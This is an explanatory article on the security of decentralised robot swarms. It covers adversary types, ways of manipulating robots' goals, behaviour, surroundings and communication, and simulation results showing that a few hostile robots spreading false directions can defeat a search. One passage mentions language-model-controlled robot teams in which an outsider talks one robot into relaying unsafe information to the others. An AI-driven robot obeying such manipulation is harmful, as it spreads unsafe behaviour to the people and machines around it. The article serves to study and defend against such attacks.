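# The vulnerability of decentralised robot swarms to deliberate disruption

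## What is a swarm without central control, and who counts as its adversary?

A robot swarm is a large group of fairly simple autonomous robots whose collective behaviour comes from local interactions, without a central controller. Each robot senses only its immediate surroundings and communicates only with robots close by. The models for swarms are natural systems, such as the colonies of ants and termites, schools of fish and flocks of birds that Dorigo and Birattari (2007) name in *Swarm intelligence*. Şahin (2005), in *Swarm robotics*, defined the field as the study of how to design many relatively simple physical robots so that a desired collective behaviour emerges from their interactions with each other and with the environment. Later papers often repeat this definition. Emergent behaviour here means a pattern of the whole group that nobody programmed into any single robot. Researchers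 have proposed swarms for clearing landmines, searching disaster sites, exploring under water and cleaning up oil spills.

The alternative to a swarm is to have one computer control all the robots. *Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026) gives the example of warehouses, where a central planner routes hundreds of mobile robots. A planner with data on every robot can compute near-optimal routes, and engineers can verify the result. Swarm designers mostly do without a central planner because it is impractical for their robots. Small research robots lack the radio range and bandwidth to report to a centre, a thousand robots have more combinations of moves than a planner can work through, and caves and the deep sea offer no reliable signal. Some recent designs combine the two approaches by having the robots elect a temporary "brain" robot to supervise others. *Facultative Swarming* proposes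 fleets that run under a planner in good conditions and switch to swarming when the link fails or comes under attack.

### The loop that each robot runs

Each robot in a swarm repeatedly reads its sensors, exchanges information with neighbours in range, applies a local rule, and then moves or changes what it transmits. That range can be very short. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) simulated robots that communicated over 13 centimetres in an arena of 3.55 square metres, so each robot's communication range covered about 1.5% of the floor.

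Sargeant (2019), in *The Detection Of Malicious Activities Within A Robotic Swarm*, a doctoral thesis at the University of London, writes the cycle as a state update. In simplified notation:

*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *f*( *s*ᵢ(*t*), *N*ᵢ(*t*), *e*ᵢ(*t*) )

Here *s*ᵢ is the state of robot *i* (such as its position, speed, goal and battery level), *N*ᵢ is the set of states of the neighbours it can currently sense or hear, and *e*ᵢ is the nearby environment. Nothing in the formula refers to the swarm as a whole. Robots can still influence others far away. Robot D, for example, affects B and C, which in turn affect A, even if A and D never come within range of each other.

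Gathering in one place is a simple example of a group pattern that arises from individual behaviour. Suppose each robot wanders at random and is more likely to stop when more stationary robots are around it. Two robots meet by chance and stop. A third, passing by, is now more likely to stop there than anywhere else, and a fourth more likely still. If robots also leave small clusters sooner than large ones, the small clusters break up and their robots join larger ones, until most of the swarm is in one place. No robot is instructed to form a single cluster or can tell when one has formed.

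Working back from a desired pattern to a rule is hard because the requirements concern the group, but the designer can only program individuals. Designers usually proceed by trial and error, and IRIDIA, the swarm robotics laboratory of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, calls the design of swarms "more of an art than a science". Exhaustive analysis is rarely possible. Sargeant calculates that ten robots with four yes-or-no attributes each have about 1.1 trillion joint states, which is why the thesis, like much of the research on attacks, relies on simulation.

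### Four tasks

Research on attacks often uses the same handful of tasks. In one of them, the robots have to agree on a number that none of them can measure reliably alone. In a common laboratory version, which Strobel and colleagues introduced and Zakir and colleagues reuse, the swarm must estimate what share of a floor's black and white tiles is white. Each robot moves around, samples the floor and shares its estimate. In the simplest scheme, two robots that meet both adopt the average of their estimates, so 30% and 20% both become 25%, and many such meetings pull the group towards one value. Honest robots can still disagree a good deal, because one that happens to spend its time in a white patch will report too much white. Zakir and colleagues set the true share at 25% but grouped the tiles in clusters, and in a run with 12 honest robots the final estimates varied widely.

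Averaging does not work when a swarm has to choose between separate options, such as two sites. Getting the swarm to agree on the best of n options is called the best-of-n problem. In a typical solution, each robot holds one opinion at a time, inspects the option it favours, and then advertises it to neighbours, for longer if the option looks better. Neighbours copy an opinion they hear, or the majority opinion around them. Better options therefore gain supporters faster, and small early leads grow. Both this process and the averaging of estimates are forms of consensus, in which robots reach a common value or choice by exchanging information with neighbours.

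Foraging by trails needs no direct messages. An ant that finds food lays a scent on its way home, and other ants follow the scent and add their own. Short routes collect more scent than long ones because ants complete them more often. Biologists call this stigmergy, or communication through traces left in the environment. *Security in Swarm Robotics* (Laing, Ng and colleagues, 2016) describes several substitutes for scent that robots can use, including electronic markers and stationary robots that relay messages to those passing by. In Sargeant's example of landmine clearance, a robot that finds a mine marks the spot with a scent that draws others in to help. The traces fade, so the swarm can stop returning to a source that has run out.

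Robots can move in formation as if springs connected them. Each robot steers away from a neighbour that is too close and back towards one that is too far, and the distance at which these two tendencies balance sets the spacing of the group. In many versions, each robot also turns towards the average heading of its neighbours, so the whole flock can turn together without a leader. IRIDIA calls this approach virtual physics because the forces exist only in the robots' software. Collision avoidance is one of the most critical parts of moving in formation, according to *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (2025), especially when the robots move fast or close together.

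### How the security question arose

Most swarm research has assumed that nobody was trying to disrupt the task. In *Security Challenges for Swarm Robotics*, Higgins, Tomlinson and Martin (2008) made what they believed was the first attempt to categorise the security problems of swarms, although Winfield and Nembrini had earlier listed several threats as hazards. As a warning, they cited first-generation mobile phones, which were easy to clone because they broadcast their identity openly. Anyone with a suitable radio receiver could also listen to calls, and fixing these flaws afterwards was expensive. Higgins and colleagues wanted researchers to address security before swarms were widely deployed.

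Much of their list, including weak batteries, the risk of theft and the difficulty of managing cryptographic keys, would fit any network of small wireless devices. But in *Threats to the Swarm*, the journal paper that followed, Higgins, Tomlinson and Martin (2009) singled out three features as peculiar to swarms. First, swarms may use unusually varied communication channels. Engineers understand the security of radio and infrared well, but robots may also signal with coloured lights, sound, touch, body patterns or traces on the ground. Second, ordinary network security depends on knowing who sent a message, but swarm robots are often interchangeable, and a designer may not want them to have individual identities. Third, a swarm's behaviour is emergent and adaptive, so an intruder can change what the group does simply by taking part in it.

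Eighteen years after the 2008 report, Zakir and colleagues still describe security in swarm robotics as largely an afterthought.

### Inside and outside

Laing and colleagues divide attackers into intruders and traitors. An intruder, or external adversary, is not a member of the swarm and attacks through radio, the robots' sensors, the surroundings or its physical presence. A traitor, or internal adversary, acts through a robot that the others accept as a member, such as one that somebody has captured, reprogrammed and put back. Laing and colleagues consider the traitor much stronger because it holds whatever secret keys the owner installed before deployment, so its false messages pass every authenticity check.

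Experimenters more often speak of Byzantine robots, a term from distributed computing for robots whose actual behaviour departs from their intended behaviour, through fault or malice. Covering both causes is useful because a robot with a broken sensor and a robot under hostile control may send their neighbours the same false report, for example that the floor has no white tiles. The term overlaps only partly with "internal adversary", since a Byzantine robot may simply be broken. An internal adversary may also show no abnormal behaviour to its neighbours, as when a hijacked robot does its job while secretly recording what it observes. Chen and Ng (2021), in *Securing emergent behaviour in swarm robotics*, call this a passive insider and expect it to be hard to identify.

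Chen and Ng distinguish insiders, who have access to the swarm's cryptographic keys and credentials, from outsiders, who do not. This distinction works well enough when robots exchange signed messages, but much less well when they only observe each other. A robot that keeps formation by observing its neighbours' distance and speed does not check their keys, and Chen and Ng concede that it is unclear what an outsider is in that setting. They get round the problem by assuming that a foreign robot would look different or fail some authentication step.

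Some researchers have proposed that robots recognise fellow members by their behaviour or physical traits, but Laing and colleagues object that an outsider can observe and copy both. A foreign robot that moves like a member then gains a member's influence, whether or not it has keys. Judged by its effect, it is an internal adversary once the others respond to it as a member. Such a robot need not be hostile. Higgins and colleagues imagined a pollution-cleaning swarm whose collective behaviour changes when it encounters a stray device from another swarm with a different goal.

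An outsider can also cause harm through a member of the group. *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (2026) concerns teams of robots controlled by language models, which are not swarms in the classic sense. In one of its scenarios, the attacker never joins the team or sees its internal messages, but talks to a single exposed robot in ordinary language. That robot, still a legitimate member, can relay unsafe information to the rest. Members can also do harm in ways that require no membership. In *Swarm Oracle* (2025), a study of swarms that must agree on what they observe, some of the attacking robots physically block others and partly cover the landmark that the swarm is trying to identify.

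A closed swarm has a fixed, known membership, while an open swarm lets robots join and leave during operation. An owner can add robots to an open swarm when the work grows, but Zakir and colleagues point out that the swarm has no built-in way to check whether a newcomer can be trusted. Open swarms are also vulnerable to the Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many members to gain influence. The traditional remedy is to check each robot's identity once, when it joins, but *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) judges this insufficient for drone swarms whose members keep joining, leaving and changing roles.

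Interchangeable robots make this worse. Proof that a robot belongs to the swarm is enough to guard against outsiders, but Laing and colleagues explain that guarding against a traitor requires the other robots to know which member they are dealing with. Otherwise, if a robot misbehaves, leaves and later returns, the others can't connect it to its earlier behaviour.

### What an attacker brings

Attackers differ in more than position. Sargeant starts with motive, rated from indifferent to focused on a scale from a British government security standard. One attacker may need to stop a swarm completely, another only to delay it, and some will attack just to prove that they can. Motive can also change during an operation. Someone guarding a site may ignore a distant swarm, make a small effort to counter it as it approaches, and use everything they have against it once it arrives.

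An attacker's resources include money, equipment, time, access to the supply chain, and control over the ground where the swarm operates. An attacker using hostile robots would ideally need far fewer of them than the swarm has.

An attacker's knowledge of the swarm can range from none to a full understanding of its rules. The attacker can learn about the swarm by taking apart a captured robot, by gaining access to the design or manufacturing process, or, to a limited extent, by watching how the swarm reacts. Sargeant holds that an attacker without this knowledge can still use any general line of attack, whether the target is a robot's goal, its behaviour, its physical surroundings or the communication that passes through them. Such an attacker can smash robots or build a wall, for example, but its attacks will be less subtle.

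Sargeant calls an attack stealthy if it is difficult for both the swarm and an outside operator monitoring it to detect. Knowing how the swarm works makes an attack much easier to hide. In experiments by Zakir and colleagues, for example, "smart" Byzantine robots exploit a published rule for rejecting outliers by reporting values just inside the accepted range. Some attackers do not care about staying hidden, and one who starts quietly may switch to open disruption if stealth fails.

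Chen and Ng also distinguish between local and global adversaries, which suits swarms particularly well. A local adversary can affect only the robots near it and cannot see the others. A global adversary can see the behaviour of the entire swarm, which no robot in the swarm can do, and could coordinate disruptions in several places to break up the emergent behaviour more efficiently.

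## In what ways can an attacker manipulate a swarm?

No single robot or computer controls a swarm's collective behaviour, so an attacker has to change what individual robots do and rely on their interactions to spread the change. Sargeant and Allan Tomlinson distinguish four ways to do this, which are manipulating a robot's goal, its behaviour, the physical structure of its surroundings, or the communication that passes through those surroundings. Researchers who simulate attacks on swarm voting have since adopted the same four categories.

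### A model of the swarm and its attacker

The scheme builds on a general model of a swarm, which Sargeant and Tomlinson (2013), in *Modelling malicious entities in a robotic swarm*, extended to include malicious robots. In simplified notation, the version in Sargeant's thesis has three sets:

- *O* = {*o*₁, …, *o*ₙ}, the original swarm of *n* robots
- *M* = {*m*₁, …, *m*ₖ}, the malicious swarm of *k* robots
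- *E* = {*e*₁, …, *e*ⱼ}, the parts of the environment in which both operate

Each set has attributes. *A*(*O*) describes the original swarm as a whole, for example its overall goal and the time allowed for it. *A*(*o*) describes one of its robots, and its values at any moment make up that robot's state. *A*(*M*), *A*(*m*) and *A*(*E*) do the same for the attacker's robots and the surroundings. Sargeant separates the attributes of the swarm from those of its robots because the two can diverge. For example, a swarm may have to reach a place by a certain time while each robot only looks for the most efficient route, so the swarm can arrive late even if every robot does its job correctly.

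Hostile robots can interact with the original ones only through attributes that both kinds have, written *A*(*o*) ∩ *A*(*m*). In one of Sargeant's examples, robots searching for a target share its distance and the age of that information. A hostile robot has the same two attributes but sets them to a random distance and a falsely recent age. Other attributes can differ. In the landmine example, a hostile robot might move twice as fast as the robots it is chasing, and it doesn't need to monitor its battery because it never has to leave the minefield.

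A robot adopts a goal, such as searching or returning to base, when the condition for that goal becomes true. Like the robot's state update, this condition depends on the robot itself, its neighbours and the nearby environment. A false value in any of these inputs can therefore switch the robot to the wrong goal, and the effect then spreads from neighbour to neighbour. The attacker's ultimate target is the goal in *A*(*O*), or the speed at which the swarm reaches it.

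The model does not predict how many robots an attacker must alter. Sargeant writes only that it must be as many as the attack requires, and leaves the numbers to simulation. *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, a study by Jung, Ahad and colleagues that tests swarm software for exploitable errors, calls this earlier work conceptual for much the same reason.

### The four manipulations

To illustrate the manipulation of goals, Sargeant describes a disaster area where each robot is either searching for survivors or returning to its release point. An attacker who can trigger the switch from searching to returning can make a fully working robot abandon its search. Sargeant compares the robot to a honeybee that responds to a false alarm by flying back to defend the hive. The colony then collects less food, even though no bee has been harmed.

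Manipulating behaviour means exploiting a rule that robots follow correctly. For example, if robots keep a minimum distance from their neighbours, a hostile robot can move closer than that, and the nearest robot will move away. By repeating this, the attacker can push robots out of position without touching them or sending a message.

Jung and colleagues tested this kind of attack in simulation. Their attack drones flew among groups of 4 to 15 drones without ramming them. The groups ran four published algorithms for navigation, search or rescue. A mission counted as failed if it took more than about twice its usual time, or if a member crashed into an object or another member. The tests uncovered 42 flaws, all of which the algorithms' developers confirmed. In one algorithm, drones bid for search tasks, but a crashed drone could still be given one, and the swarm then waited for it indefinitely.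 Another algorithm pulled stragglers back towards the group so strongly that a drone could fly into a wall on the way.

Altering the physical surroundings is the crudest of the four. Sargeant's examples are high walls, moats and ditches around a place to defend it against ground robots. These can stop the robots or guide them elsewhere. The attacker needs no hostile robots for this, so *M* can be empty. Debris that nobody knew about when the swarm set out can have the same effect by accident.

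An attacker can manipulate communication by jamming the radio, or by adding or removing the chemicals that robots use as scent. It can also send false messages, and Sargeant shows that their success depends partly on the terrain. If a river has one bridge and all messages between the two banks pass through robots on it, a hostile robot there can receive "target located" and pass on "no target located". On open ground this fails, because the true message travels around the hostile robot through other members. The hostile robot can still mislead the swarm there by announcing a false target location that looks like better information, because honest robots then spread it themselves and the search party follows it.

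### One rescue search, disrupted in four ways

An attacker might want to stop a swarm from searching the east wing of a collapsed building. The robots spread out, keep their distance from each other, report survivors to their neighbours, and return to the entrance when the search is over.

The attacker could make the robots in that wing switch to returning, for instance by sending a false signal that rescuers have found everyone. Sargeant's thesis assumes that nobody outside can command a swarm after its release, but acknowledges that real operators may want to. Firefighters might recall robots from a burning building once everyone is out, or stop them if they are disturbing debris and endangering survivors. Such a recall command would be an obvious target for an attacker trying to manipulate the robots' goals.

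Alternatively, a few hostile robots could stand near the entrance to the east wing. The searchers would keep their usual distance from them and drift towards other rooms, while continuing to search and report. The attacker could also block the corridor with rubble. If the searchers did enter the wing and find a survivor, the attacker could jam their calls to other robots for help, or use a false report to draw the helpers to the west wing.

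To an operator outside, all four attacks might look alike at first, because in each case nobody has come out of the east wing. But the remedies have little in common. If robots obeyed only recall commands with a valid digital signature, a false recall would fail. This would not affect the hostile robots at the entrance, which don't need to send any messages.

### How the scheme relates to ordinary security threats

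*Review of Potential Attacks on Robotic Swarms* (Sargeant and Tomlinson, 2018) concludes that swarms face the same threats as traditional computer systems. But attackers can carry out those threats in different ways against a swarm, mainly because changing individual robots can alter the emergent behaviour of the group. A threat here is a kind of harm, or a step that makes harm possible, whereas the four manipulations describe where the attacker intervenes. The paper does not match the two lists item by item, but the definitions suggest the following pairing.

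| Ordinary threat | What it means for a swarm | Manipulation involved |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | The swarm cannot do its task, or does it too slowly | Any of the four |
| Masquerade | A hostile robot passes for a member | None by itself, but it makes manipulating behaviour and communication easier |
| Eavesdropping | An attacker reads the robots' messages | None by itself, but it helps the attacker choose which messages to change or block |
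| Altered messages | A robot changes a report before passing it on, or somebody changes a scent trail | Communication |
| Misappropriation | The swarm does its usual work for somebody else's benefit | Goal, or communication about where to work |

Sargeant's example of misappropriation is a swarm that surveys land for minerals. A rival company alters the swarm's behaviour so that it does the same survey somewhere else for the rival. No robot breaks down, and each still does the work its owner bought it to do.

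Some familiar attacks take a different form in a swarm. In a replay attack, an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later, often without knowing what it means. If the robots communicate by scent, the attacker could collect the chemical from the ground and release it later. Other threats to ordinary systems, such as users gaining privileges above their rank, have little relevance to a pure swarm because it has no ranks. However, Sargeant notes that practical swarms may include robots with special roles.

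Sargeant also claims, too broadly, that attacks designed for wireless sensor networks would not work against swarms, because those networks have a hierarchy and send their data to a central collection point. The attacks listed include the Sybil attack, which Zakir and colleagues treat as a serious danger to open swarms, and selective forwarding, in which a member passes on some messages and drops others. The thesis itself describes how a hostile robot could use selective forwarding inside a swarm.

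### Attacks that fit more than one category

The four categories overlap, partly because goal and behaviour describe what changes in the robot, while environment and communication describe how the attacker changes it. The bee that flies home to defend its hive, for example, has a new goal, which it acquired through communication in the form of a false alarm. In the model, a robot's goal is also one of the attributes that determine its behaviour, so manipulating the goal is a special case of manipulating those attributes.

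An attack is often clearer with two labels, one for what it changes and one for how. A false recall changes a goal through communication, and a wall changes behaviour through the environment. Some attacks still do not fit. An attacker who captures and reprograms a robot changes its goal directly, without needing to deceive it. A hostile robot that crowds its neighbours acts through its physical presence, which is neither communication nor quite part of the environment.

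Scent trails are hard to classify because they are both part of the environment and a message. Sargeant classes them as communication, which makes sense if the test is whether robots respond to something as information. By that test, washing away a trail is an attack on communication and digging a ditch is not, even though both alter the ground. The distinction matters for defence because a radio message can carry proof of who sent it, but a patch of scent cannot. Some obstacles still belong in both categories, such as a wall that can block both the robots and their radio.

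False position signals are even harder to classify. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, study drones that share their position and speed, and steer to reach a destination, avoid collisions and stay in formation. In their simulated attack, an attacker feeds a false satellite position to one drone. That drone, otherwise working normally, reports the wrong position, and a second drone tries to stay in formation with it. Staying in formation can outweigh avoiding an obstacle, so the second drone can crash even though its own sensors work correctly.

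The attacker in this study cannot read or change the messages between drones, so encrypting them would not help. The false signal enters through a sensor, the drones spread it through unaltered messages, and the damage comes from how the steering rule balances the drones' aims. If satellite signals count as communication, this is an attack on behaviour through communication, but that label leaves out that every message inside the swarm was genuine.

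*Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* describes a similar overlap in robots that cooperate to avoid each other. It introduces Raven, a tool that searches for false data that would mislead such robots but is within the normal error of their sensors. In tests on two simulators and on small real drones, a single piece of false data could push robots off course or make them collide. The attacker corrupts data but relies on the robots to respond to it as their rules require.

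### A later classification

In *Scenarios for Trust Management in Swarm Robotics*, Vojnar, Bierska and Buhnova (2024) collected scenarios such as foraging, mapping and flocking from 19 papers and asked how a disloyal member could spoil each one. One of their methods was to treat the opposite of the swarm's task as a possible attack. They grouped the results under seven headings: manipulating or ignoring information, manipulating communication channels, making false promises of performance, misusing authority, physical attacks, attacks on a robot's internal intelligence, and attacks on decision-making.

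They treat communication in more detail than Sargeant does. They separate the content of messages from the channel that carries them, and divide false content by its source. A robot can lie about itself, for example about its battery, and the others have no way to check. It can lie about its surroundings, which other robots may be able to inspect. It can also alter information it received from others. The type of false content affects whether honest robots have any chance of detecting it.

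Vojnar and colleagues also include attacks that don't obviously fit into Sargeant's scheme. A robot may promise to finish a task and never do it, so that the others waste time waiting. In swarms that have leaders, it may become one and give harmful orders. The physical attacks they list include destroying robots, kidnapping them and changing the environment. But they have no separate heading for changing a robot's goal, and because they focus on disloyal members, they cover outside attackers less. Sargeant's scheme is more useful for finding where an attacker could intervene in a given design, and theirs for working out what could go wrong in a particular task.

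Vojnar and colleagues predicted many of the attacks from descriptions of the tasks because they found so little published research on the subject. A longer list is therefore not evidence that more attacks work.

### Which manipulations researchers have studied

Communication has received the most attention. According to Zakir and colleagues, research on securing swarms has concentrated on collective decisions, especially the best-of-n problem. False messages or malicious members can prevent the swarm from ever agreeing, which Zakir and colleagues compare to denial of service, or lead it to agree on a worse option, which they call the wrong addressing problem. Sargeant's own simulations also dealt mainly with attacks on communication: jamming, false navigation reports and false scent.

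Behaviour is the next most studied means of manipulation, largely because of recent tools that search drone algorithms for weaknesses. This category includes the studies by Jung and colleagues and by Yao and colleagues, as well as Raven, although Raven and the Yao study also involve false data.

Goals and physical surroundings appear to be the least studied targets. Experimenters seldom treat a change of goal as a separate attack, perhaps because it usually results from a false message and they record it as one. *Swarm Oracle* had robots that partly covered a landmark, but experiments rarely include deliberate changes to the terrain, perhaps because a wall's effect on a ground robot seems too obvious to test. Sargeant's other suggestion, that an attacker could arrange obstacles to guide a swarm somewhere, is less obvious and seems to have had little testing.

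## Does having many robots protect a swarm from attack?

Losing a few robots should matter less to a swarm of hundreds than to a team of three, because the others can carry on. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, describe an "original and pivotal assumption" of swarm robotics, which is that large numbers and decentralised organisation are enough to make a swarm both robust against malfunctioning robots and secure against malicious ones. Experiments support the claim about malfunctioning robots, with some important exceptions, but mostly contradict the claim about malicious ones.

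### The case for safety in numbers

Şahin's *Swarm robotics* gave four reasons to expect swarms to be robust. A working robot can take over from a broken one. Destroying part of the swarm does not stop the coordination, because no single part is in charge. Simple robots have less that can break, and many robots measuring the same thing can average out the noise in their sensors. All four concern breakdowns and disturbances, and Şahin did not discuss robots that deceive each other.

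Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, made a stronger case. A swarm has no component whose failure stops everything, and its designers get this for free, whereas engineers of conventional distributed systems have to work hard for it. They even suggested that a swarm may tolerate members that actively work against it. In the simplest calculation, each of *N* robots fails independently with probability *p*, and any one survivor can finish the job. The reliability of the swarm is then

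*R* = 1 − *p*ᴺ

When ten robots each have an independent 10% chance of failing on a mission, all ten fail together only once in ten billion missions. If redundancy alone determined whether a swarm survived an attack, an attacker would have to disable nearly every robot.

Having many robots helps communication in a similar way, because messages can travel around a blocked robot unless it is on the only route, as in the earlier bridge example.

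However, Winfield and Nembrini did not trust the simple formula. Most swarm behaviours need a minimum number of robots, so a single working robot is not enough. A robot can also fail in a way that hinders the others.

### Partly broken robots do more harm than dead ones

Winfield and Nembrini examined six possible faults in a swarm that stays together by radio, moves towards a beacon and surrounds it. They judged how each fault would affect five group behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious one. The complete breakdown of a robot was the least harmful fault, because the others steer around it. In all six serious cases, the robot could no longer travel. If a robot's motors fail but its radio still works, for example, its neighbours still treat it as a member and try to stay close to it, which holds the group back.

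They then wrote a second formula, in which *a* is the probability that a robot becomes an anchor and *d* the probability that it dies completely:

*R* = (1 − *a*)ᴺ − *d*ᴺ

The first term is the probability that no robot becomes an anchor, and it shrinks as the swarm grows. With *a* at 0.1% and *d* at 10%, the most reliable swarm has between three and four robots, which is too few for the behaviours Winfield and Nembrini wanted. They warned against taking this number seriously, and the formula is certainly too pessimistic, since it assumes that a single anchor ruins the mission. But it does show that adding robots makes it less likely that all of them fail completely and more likely that at least one fails in a harmful way.

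Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured the anchoring effect with ten small laboratory robots moving towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could detect whether the beacon's light was reaching it, but not which direction the beacon was in. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference was enough to move the whole group towards the beacon. The method needed at least five robots to work. The researchers then made robots fail on purpose and timed how long the rest took to leave them behind.

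| Failed robots | Average time to leave them behind |
|---|---|
| No slowdown (baseline) | 328 seconds |
| One dead | 387 seconds |
| Two dead | 453 seconds |
| One with only its motors failed | 879 seconds |
| Two with only their motors failed | 1,279 seconds |

The times varied a lot across the ten runs of each kind. With two anchors, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs, and up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

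Adding robots would not have solved this. In this design, a swarm's diameter grows with the square root of the number of robots and its speed falls by the same factor, so the time it needs to get clear of an anchor is proportional to the number of robots. A larger swarm also has more failures per hour, so at some size new anchors appear faster than the swarm can escape old ones. Bjerknes and Winfield calculated that reliability would drop to 50% at 40 robots if each robot failed about once every eight hours. They extrapolated from trials with ten robots and assumed that every failure was of this kind, the worst for the swarm. In their model, making the robots sturdier helped much more. With one failure per robot every 24 hours, a swarm of about 70 could still be 90% reliable, compared with 20 at the higher failure rate.

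Earlier researchers concluded that large swarms need something like an immune response to members that have failed or gone rogue. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) similarly argues that swarms have some innate robustness but need active measures against faults, because partly failed robots that influence others can badly reduce performance.

Nobody was attacking these robots. An attacker who takes over a robot can choose how it misbehaves instead of waiting for the worst kind of fault to occur by chance, and can make it do much more than stand still.

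### A search under attack

Sargeant tested what malicious robots could do to a swarm that guides one of its members to a target. The simulations used a navigation method that Ducatelle and colleagues had developed and tried on real robots. One robot, the searcher, looked for a target in an arena measuring 20 by 20 units. Between 10 and 90 helper robots wandered about as if busy with other work, and passed on directions when they met. Sargeant ran the search in open space, in a simple maze and in a complex maze, with up to ten malicious robots.

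Directions consist of the estimated distance to the target, *d*, and the reading *s* of a counter that the target raises at regular intervals, so a higher *s* means fresher information. A robot that receives a new pair (*s*′, *d*′) from a neighbour first adds its own distance from that neighbour to *d*′. It then replaces its old directions if

*s*′ > *s*, or *s*′ = *s* and *d*′ < *d*

The searcher uses a similar test and heads for the robot that sent the better directions. If it arrives without receiving better directions, it sets off in a random direction. Without attackers, this works well and more helpers make the search faster. The robots do not check who sent a message, because Sargeant was interested in machines too simple for encryption or authentication.

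Sargeant first tested jammers that each blocked communication over an area as wide as a robot's normal range, for five time steps at a time, with a 1% to 5% chance of jamming. One to ten jammers had little or no effect on the search, whether they stood still or moved, and with or without a maze, because messages went around the blocked area or the robots soon wandered out of it. When the swarm could see the jammers, the search became slightly faster, because the jammers passed on directions like ordinary helpers whenever they were not jamming.

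This was a mild form of jamming, so the result doesn't show that swarms are immune to jamming. In another test, the attacker behaved like a searcher until it found the target, then jammed all communication around the target. If the attacker arrived first, the real searcher never succeeded, even when it passed right by the target. Having many helpers to carry the message made no difference, because only the target could send it.

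False directions did far more damage than scattered jamming. In the simplest version, a single malicious robot wandered at random and broadcast directions that always looked better than the real ones. The average search took at least 240% longer than without it, and in the worst case over 21,000% longer, or more than 200 times as long. The helpers spread the false directions, and the searcher followed the malicious robot around until it happened to pass the target. The percentage increase tended to be larger with more helpers. This may be partly because searches with many helpers are normally quick, so the same delay is a larger percentage of the usual time.

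A more careful attacker, which Sargeant calls a hunter, had a slightly longer communication range than the other robots. It used the swarm's own directions to find the target, stopped just out of the target's range, and advertised itself as the better destination. Searchers came to it and got stuck. In open space, four hunters cut the share of successful searches to below 20%, and in some settings to about 1%. In the simple maze, between 10% and 30% of searches still succeeded with four hunters, and it took eight to get below 20%. The searches that did succeed were faster than normal, because the hunters' longer range spread directions further and sometimes drew a searcher close enough to find the real target.

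The hunter needs a better radio than the other robots, but Sargeant also tried an attack that a captured robot could carry out with new software alone. The malicious robot finds the target, then moves away while giving out unattractive directions so that no other robot follows it too early. Once out of the target's range, it starts signalling that the target is very close. In the small arena this only delayed the search, because the malicious robot bounced off a wall and often led the searcher back to where it should have gone. Using more than one or two such robots added little to the delay.

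Sargeant then made the malicious robot stop when it reached a wall, and many searches now failed altogether. In open space, one malicious robot among 90 helpers (about 1% of the group) did as much harm as six among 20 (about 23%). With 90 helpers and ten malicious robots, the searches failed completely. In the simple maze, the number of helpers made little difference to the attack, because the walls limited how far the false directions could travel.

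### Why more robots can spread a lie further

Extra robots protect a swarm well against missing information. If one helper robot is silent, broken or jammed, another can deliver the same directions. But the helpers pass on whichever directions look best and cannot check whether they are true, so adding helpers also makes false directions more likely to get through.

The rule for choosing directions makes this worse. A robot keeps only the freshest and shortest directions it has heard, so a single false message that looks slightly better can override a hundred genuine ones, even though losing some of the genuine messages hardly changes the result. A swarm that compared several reports before acting would be harder to fool this way, but it might also react more slowly to real news.

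Authentication would solve only part of the problem. The target could sign its counter so that nobody else could forge a newer value. But it couldn't sign the distance, because every robot that passes on directions has to change it. A malicious member of the swarm could therefore repeat the latest genuine counter value and claim to be right next to the target.

These results show that having many honest robots does not by itself protect a swarm, and can even help the attacker. They come from simulations of one navigation method, with a single searcher in a small arena where messages always arrived intact, so they do not show that one robot can mislead every swarm.

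### How likely is one bad robot?

If a single malicious robot can be enough, it matters how likely a swarm is to contain one. Suppose that each robot has a probability *p* of being compromised, independently of the others. The probability that a swarm of *N* robots contains at least one compromised member is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p* is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ is about 10% for ten robots, 63% for a hundred and over 99.99% for a thousand. The term (1 − *p*)ᴺ is also why Winfield and Nembrini's second formula gives large swarms low reliability.

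The result is very different if the attacker needs a certain share of the swarm. Suppose an attack works only if at least a tenth of the robots are compromised. For a swarm of ten, that still means one robot, and the probability is still about 10%. For a swarm of a hundred, it means ten robots, and the probability falls to about one in 13 million. A large swarm is therefore much safer than a small one if its rules force an attacker to control a fixed share of it, and much less safe if one robot is enough.

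Both calculations assume that each robot is compromised independently of the others. Robots built to the same design often share the same flaws, so an attacker who finds a way into one robot may be able to take over many others.

### What a central controller would change

A central controller could help a good deal against the attacks in Sargeant's simulations. If it received every robot's report, it could detect that two different places were being advertised as the target, which individual robots might not notice. It would still have to determine which report was true.

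A central controller could also respond faster. *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints* (2026) describes such a response in networks that manage energy. Once the system has identified a malicious member, the controller can tell all the others to exclude it, change which members communicate with each other, and reassign its work, such as running a solar power unit. In a swarm, the warning would have to pass from robot to robot, and the malicious robot could send false warnings of its own.

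Central control can also cope better with broken parts than distributed control, contrary to what swarm researchers often assume. *Learning to crawl* (2025) simulated a crawling machine with 12 suckers. When one random sucker failed, performance fell by less than 10% under central control and by about 20% under distributed control. When the sucker at the head failed, performance fell by 60% in the fully distributed version and by less than 20% in the most robust of the more centralised versions. These results come from one connected body rather than a swarm, and they cover failed suckers, not a failed controller.

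The controller is a new weakness. According to *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms*, the controller must be working, able to communicate with every robot, and equipped with enough computing power to plan for all of them. An attacker can try to undermine any of these conditions. Zhou and Hunt note that the radio link to the controller can reveal the robots' locations, even to a listener who cannot read the messages. Worse, an attacker who takes over the controller or forges its commands can direct the whole fleet at once.

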